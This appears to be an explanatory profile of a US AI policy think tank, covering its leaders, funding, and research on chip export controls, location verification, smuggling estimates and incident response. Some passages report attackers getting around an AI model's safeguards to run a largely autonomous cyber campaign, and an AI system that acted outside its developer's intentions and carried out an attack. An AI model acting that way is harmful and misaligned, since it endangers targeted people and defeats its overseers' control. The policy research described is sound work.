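# The people of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: leaders, researchers and staff moves

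## What is the institute, and who has led it?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a nonpartisan US think tank that studies what advanced artificial intelligence means for national security and international relations. Its researchers write reports and memos, and they brief officials, mainly in Washington. It began as a team inside Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that Peter Wildeford co-founded, and took its current name in autumn 2023. Joint directors ran it before it appointed an executive director in 2025. Wildeford and Michael Aird, both co-founders of the institute, have since left its staff.

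### From research team to think tank

In June 2023 the institute was still Rethink Priorities' AI Governance and Strategy team. *RP's AI Governance and Strategy Team* (Aird and colleagues, 2023) describes eleven staff in four small groups, one each for compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models), China, the safety practices of AI companies, and US regulation. Rethink Priorities later announced in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* that it had launched the institute. The announcement is undated, but Aird was a co-director of the institute until November 2023, so the launch came no later than that month.

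The new think tank had three teams, which IAPS's own *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* listed as AI regulation, compute governance, and international governance and China. By November 2026 the names were different. According to IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, the research areas are now:

- Frontier Security, which covers AI-driven cyberattacks, research into making AI dependable in high-stakes uses, and government preparedness for emergencies;
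- Compute Policy, which covers the enforcement of US export controls on chips, hardware features that let someone verify or limit how a chip is used, and supply chain security;
- International Strategy, which covers competition between the United States and China and the government institutes that test AI models.

IAPS has replaced "regulation" with "security" in its team names. The change fits the kind of leader it has hired since 2024.

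IAPS operates under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, an arrangement in which an established charity provides a project's legal home, board oversight and administration. Rethink Priorities' operations department does the institute's administrative work, and IAPS is accountable to Rethink Priorities' board of directors. This was still the arrangement on 3 June 2026, when the web page for *After Mythos* (2026), a policy paper by IAPS researcher O'Brien, described the institute as a project sponsored by Rethink Priorities.

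Most of the institute's publicly recorded funding traces back to Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaking organisation, which recommended $2,916,898 in January 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2024) lists a further $828,049 that April. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) lists $11,510,081 over two years, awarded in April 2025 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which channels donations from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, contributed $572,000 in 2025, more than half of it as a matching pledge, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*.

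IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations, including the AI companies whose conduct it studies. This policy does not prevent it from depending on a single philanthropic funder. About 96 per cent of the money in these four grants came on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

### From co-leads to an executive director

Aird was co-lead of the team at Rethink Priorities in June 2023 and then co-director of IAPS. He had been a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk and at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which both studied large-scale risks to humanity's future.

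Aird left the co-directorship in November 2023, within months of the launch, for RAND, an American policy research organisation. IAPS's staff page *Michael Aird* still lists him as a fellow there, but it is out of date. According to Longview's *Michael Aird*, he rose to associate director of RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, having joined the centre's predecessor in its early months and helped it grow to more than 100 people. He is now AI Program Director at Longview Philanthropy, where he leads AI grantmaking. Longview also lists him as an advisor to IAPS, so he helps direct philanthropic money for AI work while advising a think tank that depends on such money. None of the four grants above came from Longview.

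After Aird left, Amanda El-Dakhakhni and Zoe Williams led the institute as Acting Co-Directors. El-Dakhakhni is a lawyer who had worked in the US Senate, a US Attorney's Office and the Obama White House. She had then advised technology companies on policy, including Uber and Cruise (General Motors' self-driving car business), according to IAPS's staff page *Amanda El-Dakhakhni*. Williams had come to the institute from the technology industry. She had run a language-processing research effort across four continents and 13 teams, according to *Zoe Williams*, a biography published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy group in Washington. She had also modernised the analytics practice of New Zealand's largest online marketplace. At Rethink Priorities, she had been the research manager in the group on AI companies' safety practices. It is unclear when the two became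 acting co-directors, but El-Dakhakhni's staff page still used the title on 21 September 2025, almost two years after Aird left.

Jenny Marron joined in October 2024 as Director of Policy and Engagement. Between 2010 and 2019 she worked at the White House National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and in several posts at the State Department. There, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Welcomes Jennifer Marron as Director*, she led teams that worked on reducing violence, stabilising conflicts and using data to monitor instability around the world. Immediately before joining the institute, she led coalition work on development and humanitarian aid, according to IAPS's staff page *Jennifer Marron*. Her first job at IAPS was to bring its research to policymakers and build partnerships with them.

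She became Executive Director about a year later. The exact month is uncertain because IAPS's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director* is undated. It is listed on the institute's news page between a July 2025 item on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the December review of the year. If El-Dakhakhni's staff page was up to date on 21 September, the appointment was made between late September and December 2025.

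The same announcement ended the joint leadership. El-Dakhakhni became Director, in charge of the compute policy team, and was to spend more of her time engaging with policymakers. Williams became Managing Director, responsible for day-to-day operations, and Renan Araujo became Director of Programs, responsible for training, field-building and events. In practice Williams's job is largely about research. By April 2026 she oversaw all three research teams as well as organisational planning, according to IAPS's staff page *Zoe Williams*. Rethink Priorities handles much of the ordinary administration.

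Leigh Nolan joined as Policy Director in 2026, no later than 12 June. According to IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*, she spent 14 years in national security work in the US government, including posts on the White House National Security Staff and at the State Department. Her most recent government position was at the Department of Defense, where she was Deputy Assistant Secretary for Defense Continuity and Mission Assurance and also acting second-in-command of the office for homeland defence and the Western Hemisphere. Her duties at IAPS (partnerships, reach, and links between research and policy) closely resemble Marron's in 2024.

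Brianna Rosen, Research Director for Frontier Security, is a former White House security official, like Marron and Nolan. She worked at the National Security Council and came to IAPS from Just Security, a law and policy forum at New York University, according to IAPS's staff page *Brianna Rosen*. Aird, an early co-director, came from research on long-term risks, but former security officials now serve as executive director, policy director and head of one of the institute's three research teams. No further leadership changes were known as of early December 2026.

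### Peter Wildeford: from strategy to advocacy

Wildeford's role at the institute is harder to infer from his titles. He worked for five years as a data scientist and software engineer before he co-founded IAPS. He then served as its Chief Advisory Executive. IAPS never publicly explained the duties of that post, but he did speak for the institute while he held it. When Marron arrived in October 2024, Wildeford, rather than either acting co-director, gave the public welcome, and he described the goal of IAPS as promoting "safety, security, innovation, and American competitiveness".

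When Marron became Executive Director, Wildeford became Chief Strategy Officer, a more clearly defined role in which he was to guide the institute's long-term vision and research priorities while others managed it. He also remained one of its most visible representatives. In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) reported that he had ended 2025 by appearing on *The Daily Show*, an American satirical news programme, to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

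He held the post for well under a year. Reletter's *The Power Law*, a directory entry for his newsletter, still listed him as working at IAPS in about March 2026. By 29 April 2026, when Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)* (2026) appeared, he was Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network. People often update such profiles late, so he could have left at any time between December 2025 and the end of April 2026, most likely in March or April. He still held the new job in November 2026, according to a mentor profile.

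Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Network separately from his research organisation, the AI Policy Institute, which describes the network as an advocacy and lobbying nonprofit. Starr's *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying* describes its tasks as educating federal lawmakers about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and lobbying them for guardrails. Much of its work concerns the risk that people lose control of such systems. The network has hired an outside lobbying firm, Skyline Capitol, and Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* counts $130,000 across four lobbying filings. The network's job advertisement *Vice President of Government Affairs* asks for someone who can turn its proposals into "concrete legislative and regulatory outcomes".

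A think tank researcher can publish a finding that a popular policy would fail, while a lobbyist starts with a policy and seeks votes for it. US tax law makes a similar distinction. A charity such as Rethink Priorities may lobby only as a limited part of its work, but a "social welfare organization" such as the AI Policy Network may lobby as its main activity.

In practice, research and advocacy overlap. IAPS counts changes in the law among its own results. In its 2025 review, it noted that the Chip Security Act drew on its research into verifying where chips are, and that a second bill, Stop Stealing Our Chips, adopted its proposal to reward people who report export violations. In June 2023, Aird and colleagues wanted the team to advocate somewhat more for particular proposals, while still spending most of its effort on working out which proposals were best. Wildeford moved into advocacy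 after his former colleagues had spent three years gradually moving towards it.

Nor has he given up research. "We do advocacy around AI safety, especially in DC," wrote Wildeford, in *Peter Wildeford*, his mentor profile for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The projects he offers there would not look out of place at a think tank:

- One begins with an imagined emergency. The president, alarmed about superintelligence, has summoned the heads of the AI companies to the White House. The researcher must answer two or three questions, such as how far ahead China really is or what the government could verify within 30 days. Each answer needs an explicit confidence level, and the result is a decision memo with a one-page list of options.
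- Another would design a counterpart for AI of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. After a crash, the law preserves the wreckage and investigators can issue subpoenas. After an AI incident, the inquiry depends on the goodwill of the company under investigation.
- A third concerns the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Wildeford cites a RAND finding that no frontier company could keep them safe from the most capable state attackers, and wants a government strategy to close the gap.
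- The last would turn research on AI control into rules that a government could enforce. Control research covers monitoring, tamper-resistant logs, and containment that researchers test against the model itself.

IAPS would release such a memo as a publication or a briefing, while Wildeford wants his ready for "future policy windows", when lawmakers are suddenly willing to act and need someone to give them a text.

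### What Wildeford argues about AI progress

Wildeford is also known for forecasting, which involves putting probabilities on future events and later checking their accuracy. MATS describes him as a top-20 forecaster on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions and ranks the people who make them. He takes the same approach to AI and foreign affairs in his newsletter, *The Power Law*, sometimes co-writing with IAPS researchers.

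Wildeford's central claim is that AI is not a normal technology. The phrase comes from a debate that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor started in 2025, when they argued that AI would spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Wildeford's profile on the social network Bluesky included his claim in November 2025, and he defended it at length in the April 2026 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The interview covered benchmark trends, the delay before businesses adopt new tools, unemployment, robotics and the growing ability of AI systems to carry out cyberattacks.

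Cyberattacks are some of the more concrete evidence for his view. In November 2025 he drew attention to a campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored attackers got around the safeguards of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which then carried out roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself. AI could do this within three years of reaching the general public, which puts pressure on governments much sooner than one would expect from the comparison with electricity. However, one campaign is weak evidence of how fast AI will change ordinary workplaces, where Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest.

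Wildeford also argued in a 2025 post that AI is probably not a financial bubble, because AI companies already had revenue, customers and plausible ways to create enormous value. He made the same case in April 2026. This forecast is hard to grade because it has no deadline and no stated threshold for being wrong.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Wildeford (2025), in *The Power Law*, called it a small step for intelligence and thought everyday users had the most to gain. In the same week he argued that the Chinese AI developer Z.ai and the chipmaker Huawei were not defeating US export controls, and that loosening the rules would give up America's advantage. The record since then is mixed. By December, IAPS reported that highly capable Chinese models dominated open source, so the advantage was smaller than supporters of the controls might have hoped. The institute had also catalogued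 evidence of large-scale chip smuggling into China. To the extent that Chinese developers relied on smuggled chips, their progress is evidence of weak enforcement more than of a failure of the controls themselves.

After a congressional hearing on AI and China, Wildeford said he worried about competition with China, the risk that whichever country builds superintelligence loses control of it, and mass unemployment. His remarks appear in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He described the risk of losing control with a phrase from Mark Beall, President of Government Affairs at the AI Policy Network, who described a race of "humanity against time". Wildeford's view of the problem was therefore already close to the network's while he worked at IAPS. He has also questioned the hope, common among people who worry about AI, that the leading company will slow down and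 use its lead to work on safety, because he thinks that company may have almost no lead.

In 2025 Wildeford predicted that a cluster of data centres for OpenAI with ten gigawatts of power, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, would be running around 2027 or 2028. Readers pushed back on LessWrong, where his account is in the name of Peter Hurford. Late that year, before events could test the forecast, he publicly withdrew it, explained that he had spoken too quickly and had been confused, and promised a more careful estimate.

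His high ranking on Metaculus deserves some weight, but it is limited evidence about AI. Predictions count towards a ranking only once their questions are resolved, so rankings favour questions that can be answered within months or a few years. Most questions about superintelligence have no answer yet. Expert opinion, for what it is worth, has moved in his direction. 80,000 Hours' *What the Hell Happened with AGI Timelines* describes how experts grew sceptical during 2025 that AGI was near. Early in 2026, many of them abruptly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI. Wildeford had been arguing that AI was no normal technology while the sceptical view still prevailed.

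## Who has studied AI chips and China, and what did they find?

The export controls that Wildeford defended work only if the chips stay with approved buyers. Two IAPS researchers, Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald, are best known for their work on this problem. Aarne studies how chips could provide proof of their location and use, and Grunewald estimates how many chips reach China despite the controls. Oliver Guest studies China and the chances of reaching agreements with it. All three were on the team by June 2023.

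### Aarne: putting the rules on the chip

Aarne wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the earlier of his two main reports, with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report argues that export controls have to cover whole countries to work, which costs American companies sales and irritates allies, and that smugglers get round them anyway. The three asked whether some of the rules could be built into the chips themselves, and they proposed two mechanisms.

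The first is verification, in which the user of a chip proves a claim about it, such as how much computation went into training a model, without handing over the model or the data. This relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the chip whose reports the owner cannot alter. The second is an operating licence, under which the chip runs only while it holds a valid key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. If the owner turned out to have bought the chip illegally, the issuer would refuse to renew the key and the chip would stop working.

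Most of the parts already exist. Apple uses on-chip security to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But companies did not build these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. The authors thought that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. Until then, they suggested making chips tamper-evident, so that inspectors could see signs of an attack. They also wanted the Commerce Department to reward chip companies that did this work by giving them better access to export markets.

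### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification is a much narrower idea, and it has gone further in Washington. Aarne and Asher Brass set it out in 2024 in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. They ruled out satellite positioning, because the signals often fail to reach the inside of a data centre and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. They proposed timing a message instead:

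1. A regulator or chip company sets up trusted servers, called landmarks, in known places.
2. A landmark sends the chip a signed challenge, a fresh message that nobody could have answered in advance.
3. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which shows that this particular chip has answered.
4. The landmark measures the delay and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

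Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away. It is probably a good deal closer, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay.

Brass and Aarne tried this with real network timings to a landmark in Osaka. From a data centre in Tokyo, the one-way time was 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. From Shanghai, it was 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 4,848 km. A delay that long doesn't prove the chip is in China, since it could also be in Japan, but it would give regulators reason to question the owner.

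This makes the check harder to cheat than it looks. Slowing a reply down only makes the chip seem further away, so a smuggler has to speed it up. One method is to lease dark fibre, a private line that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Brass and Aarne put the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which someone smuggling servers could easily afford. Dark fibre would get a smuggler past a system calibrated to ordinary internet speeds, but not past one that uses the strict limit. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a signal through any fibre takes at least 13.6 milliseconds to travel there and back.

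A laser or radio link could be faster, because light in air travels at nearly 300 km per millisecond. Regulators could use that higher speed in their calculations, but they would get more false alarms. The limit for a chip that really is in Tokyo would then be about 1,400 km, which is far enough to include Shanghai. Based on some experiments with real timings, the authors thought that nearby chips might fail such a test more than half the time. More landmarks would help, since a server in Tokyo could easily show that the Tokyo chip was outside China.

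They also conceded other weaknesses. Network delay is a poor guide to distance in some regions. A message from Seoul takes about as long to reach Shanghai as Bratislava, which is some nine times further away. An attacker who takes over landmarks can make them report false times. The secret key is perhaps the most serious problem, because someone who copied it from a chip in Shanghai could let a computer in Tokyo answer the challenges, and more careful timing would not reveal this. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel suggest recognising each chip by its distinctive physical features instead of a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

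Brass and Aarne compared the scheme to a spam filter, which is useful because most spammers are lazy. They did not claim that it would stop a determined state. They expected a few dozen landmarks to be enough for the whole world, at a total cost of under $1 million for several years. They estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty servers at the top of both ranges would cost $900,000 over three years, excluding the cost of the officials who would have to follow up every suspicious reading.

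Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have since compared the method with alternatives. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of them, Jacob Feldgoise. His team judged that only timed pings and physical inspections were secure and accurate enough for regulators to accept. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Feldgoise still thought pings had serious limitations and recommended inspections as a follow-up.

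### What Congress has done with the idea

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which drew on IAPS's location research. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require companies to fit controlled AI chips with "chip security mechanisms" before export and to report credible evidence of diversion.

The Chip Security Act has become looser since then. The original would have required location verification within six months. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reviewed the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the points are easy to follow. Timed pings are now one of about four options, the Commerce Department decides which to use, and it has up to a year to impose the requirement. Another option is "periodic" inspection, but an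 owner who knows the timetable could move chips before the inspectors arrive.

The chip industry has fought the bill, and in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, is a member. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so this is only Foster's account. It agrees with Brass and Aarne's 2024 conclusion that existing chips could probably run the check after a software update.

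Congress has shown much less interest in the operating licence. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by CAIS, an AI safety nonprofit that campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the act as requiring a kill switch. Nvidia had objected loudly to kill switches, and the clause addresses that objection. It also means a chip that fails the check keeps working, so the government must find and punish the smuggler by ordinary means. Foster wants to go further and plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. This is close to what Aarne and his co-authors proposed in January 2024.

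The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Its best chance is the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November, senators were considering adding three chip security bills to it, including the Chip Security Act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of bills on chip sales to China in the final package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

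### Aarne's later work

Aarne has meanwhile moved from single chips to larger systems. He helped design an extra processor that would sit beside an AI chip and certify what the chip had done or would do (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). The British government's research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of the idea, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covered its uses in international security. Aarne and Petrie saw the greatest advantage in agreements between states, where neither side can rely on the other's word.

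Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, applied the same thinking to whole data centres. Chips can already prove they are genuine and have the latest security updates, and some can prove which code they are running. Aarne wants to combine these proofs and add tamper-evident cameras and door records that outsiders can check. The operator could then show a regulator or a foreign government that a model was running with particular safeguards, without revealing the model. Much of the technology exists in pieces, but Aarne thinks the lack of precise standards is a large part of what holds it back, since a law or treaty cannot require something that nobody has defined.

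Onni Aarne's most recent subject is the danger that a small group could use AI to seize extreme power. This includes "AI integrity", which concerns whether someone has tampered with a model so that it secretly serves them. MATS lists him as IAPS's research lead for compute policy and says he is setting up a new workstream there called Institutional Resilience. IAPS's *Compute Policy* page also lists him as research lead, but its *Onni Aarne* page lists him as a consultant. Neither page is dated, but the new workstream suggests that the consultant page is older.

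### Grunewald: how many chips reach China?

Grunewald began studying AI chip smuggling when little of it was visible. In their first report on the subject, published by CNAS in 2023, he and Fist guessed that hundreds, or possibly low thousands, of controlled AI chips were reaching China that year. They expected the number to grow, and saw an even chance that more than 12,500 chips would get through in 2024 if Chinese buyers made a concerted effort.

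In their second report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) gave a far higher figure for 2024. Their median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power for training AI that China acquired that year (range 1 to 40 per cent).

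Much of Grunewald and Fist's evidence came from journalists. In one case, a Chinese company wanted 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a data centre so the chips would be there if Nvidia came to inspect them. Some weeks later the chips went on to China. Other smugglers labelled their shipments as tea or toys. The two also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, some of them probably fake.

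To get from these fragments to a national total, they ran a simulation that drew thousands of random combinations from ranges they considered plausible. It covered two routes into China:

- In the first, many small sellers buy chips through shell companies. The model assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.
- In the second, smugglers set up real cloud computing companies in South and Southeast Asia as fronts. The model assumes between one and ten of these, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40 to 99 per cent of them on to China.

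Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 per cent chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024, a 20 per cent chance that both routes did, and a 5 per cent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

Small sellers therefore account for most of the estimate. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and about 130 chips a month per seller, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year, not far from the published median. The number of sellers is fairly solid, because reporters and the researchers each counted about 70, but sales per seller are much less certain. The researchers' reading of the news coverage gave an average of only about 200 chips a year per seller, and at that rate 75 sellers would move 15,000. The higher figure depends on their judgement that a few very large deals, of 2,000 chips or more, belong to a bigger trade that nobody has reported. They may well be right,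 but this assumption raises the estimate by a factor of eight.

The authors acknowledged most of this. They called the result an extrapolation to help officials set priorities, and said they had focused on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail. People in Washington often leave out such caveats. In its campaign for the Chip Security Act, for example, CAIS cites "an estimated 140,000" chips without giving the range.

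Nvidia responded to earlier reports of smuggling by saying it insists that its partners obey the rules, and that illicit trade would burden its business. In 2025 its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, went further and said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That claim has since become harder to defend. In 2026 an opinion article in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, contrasted it with the cases of six men whom federal prosecutors had charged within three weeks with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

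Later counts also support a large number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, added up the public allegations of diverted or missing chips to the end of 2025 and got almost 300,000 "H100 equivalents", a unit in which a newer and faster chip counts as more than one. This is about a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself. Most of the allegations have not gone through a court, and the total excludes undetected smuggling. Tavenner cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 combined. Statistical estimates of this kind are not fully independent of the IAPS work, because Epoch AI's model of the resale market borrows parts of Grunewald and Fist's. The tally of allegations is a better check on their range, and it makes the low end look unlikely.

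They proposed better enforcement. The Commerce Department's export control bureau had about $55 million for enforcement in 2024, and a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The researchers estimated that smuggling 100,000 chips a year would bring in a gross profit of around $900 million. They recommended rewards for informants, more money for the bureau, a duty to notify it when chips change hands, and Aarne's location checks. Monthly location checks would have exposed the Malaysian scheme soon after the servers left the building.

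They also rejected the popular argument that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had proved the controls useless. DeepSeek trained the models it released in December 2024 and January 2025 on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023, so those models are weak evidence about whether the stricter rules that followed work.

China can get round the controls by making its own chips as well as by smuggling. Grunewald turned to chipmaking in February 2026 with an article on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to an AI processor and feeds it data. If the memory is slow, a fast processor sits idle much of the time. The United States leads in this technology, but gaps in its export policy are helping China to catch up, according to the summary on AI Frontiers' *Erich Grunewald*. If so, the controls would fall short even if no finished chips were smuggled.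 IAPS's undated *Erich Grunewald* lists him as a senior researcher who also works on the security of AI data centres.

### Guest: when would rival states agree?

Guest's best-known idea is the "risk awareness moment", which he introduced in 2023 while the team was still at Rethink Priorities. It is the point after which the relevant people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not certain. An accident might cause it, or concern might build up over time.

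He applied the idea in a companion report, *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*. Under an agreement to restrict the training of dangerous models, governments would have to hold back their own companies and trust, or check, that their rivals were doing the same. Few leaders would accept this while they regarded the danger as speculative. They might after a risk awareness moment, but they would be in a hurry, and it takes years to develop ways of checking what another country's data centres are doing. On this view, much of the useful work has to happen before anyone in power asks for it, which is also a good argument for Aarne's research.

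One difficulty with the concept is that an agreement between the United States and China needs both governments to be alarmed at roughly the same time. If only one is alarmed, its leaders might decide that the safest course is to race ahead instead.

Guest later studied which Chinese organisations foreign governments could talk to about AI safety. Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models, but China had no single equivalent. In 2024 Guest and Karson Elmgren published a survey of the Chinese organisations that did similar work, and found it spread across several bodies, including state-linked research institutes and standards committees. In 2025 the two joined Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in a study of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing Chinese institutions that presents itself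 abroad as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The association gives foreign governments a contact, but a network built largely for dialogue may not be able to test models as the British institute does.

He remains a researcher on the International Strategy team, where he covers China's technology policy and foreign relations, according to IAPS's undated page *Oliver Guest*. He is also an affiliate of the Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss AI risks.

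## Who has studied AI companies' safety practices, cybersecurity and government institutes?

Export controls may slow down a rival country, but they don't address dangerous models built by American companies. At IAPS, that problem has mostly fallen to Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee, Oscar Delaney, Renan Araujo and Jam Kraprayoon, who often write together or with Zoe Williams, the managing director. Their papers from 2023 and 2024 dealt largely with events that had not happened yet. Some have happened since, so readers can now compare the papers with what happened.

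### When a released model turns out to be dangerous

In 2023 researchers had written a good deal about testing models before release, and very little about what to do if the tests missed something. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave two reasons to expect misses. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to test them all, and it can become more capable after release, for example when users connect it to other software. They listed five kinds of response, roughly from mild to drastic:

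- Restrict the users, by blocking particular people or groups or by serving only an approved list.
- Limit how often people can use the model, for instance with a cap on prompts per hour.
- Restrict what the model can do, by filtering out malware or viral genomes, or by stopping customers from retraining it.
- Restrict what people use it for, by banning high-stakes applications or cutting off its access to the web and other tools.
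- Shut it down, which can mean taking it off the market, cutting the power or deleting it.

To prepare for all of these, a company must decide which threats matter, what evidence would trigger a response and who has the authority to act. Some responses should be automatic, because a filter that waits for human approval will act too late to keep a pathogen's design from a user. Others need judgement, and the authors pointed to Toyota's andon cord, which lets any worker on the production line stop it. Customers such as emergency services also need a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The authors wanted contracts to state that the developer may interrupt the service.

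In one of their scenarios, someone leaks a powerful model. Its new users devise attacks that get past the filters on a second company's model, which starts giving out a process for making airborne rabies. The second company considers keeping the service open for trusted customers, but concludes that attackers could break into those accounts, and withdraws the model from everyone.

O'Brien and colleagues doubted that companies would be so decisive. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few customers depended on either. A company whose model runs inside thousands of other products has much more to lose, especially if a less cautious rival is ready to take its customers. The toolkit is also largely useless for open models, because a developer cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded.

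Two weeks later, in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) argued for "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection so that no single failure is fatal. Their example was a B-52 bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961. The accident disabled three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its nuclear bombs, and only the last prevented a detonation.

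Ee and colleagues adapted three methods from cybersecurity for finding missing layers of defence. A company can list the essential safety activities and check that it does each one, assign safety work to every stage of a model's development, or catalogue attackers' methods and match a defence to each. They recommended starting with the list of activities, since the US standards agency NIST had already done much of the work. They then used the first two methods to examine the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. They found the commitments weak on internal governance, on reviews that could hold back a risky model, and on monitoring and incident response after release.

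Binding rules have since overtaken those commitments. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025, and California and New York adopted laws on frontier AI later that year. Incident response also faced a real case in 2026, when an AI system in the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident acted outside its developer's intentions, chose a target by itself and carried out an attack from start to finish. IAPS called it the first known case of its kind, and O'Brien worked on a memo of questions for Congress to ask the industry.

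### Who should hear about it first?

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by O'Brien and colleagues, covers an earlier stage, when someone has discovered that a model can do something dangerous and the public does not yet know. Its solution comes from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw commonly report it privately so that there is time to fix it before criminals hear of it.

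In the AI version, a "finder" reports the capability to a single coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The finder might be the developer, an outside tester or a government evaluator. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to "defenders" who can act on it. For a biological risk, these might include health officials and companies that synthesise DNA.

In the paper's example, a developer finds partway through training that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts CISA, the US cyber defence agency, which confirms the result and informs the National Security Council. The developer tightens its security, then works with federal agencies to find the flaws and get them patched. A year later a hostile state has a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

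Much of this system did not exist in 2024. Companies had no common tests, and they feared that the government would leak what they told it. Independent researchers had no clear place to send a report, and in some cases could break the law by confirming that a capability existed. No agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by AI systems. The proposal was meant to build on the main federal requirement to report test results, but that requirement came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee also proposed the idea to Congress in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists.

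### Models that the public has not seen

A reporting system matters most before a company releases a model, the period Delaney and Ashwin Acharya wrote about in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it already had another model that could reach gold-medal standard at the world's leading mathematics competition, which it did not plan to release for months. Delaney and Acharya expected such gaps to widen, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors.

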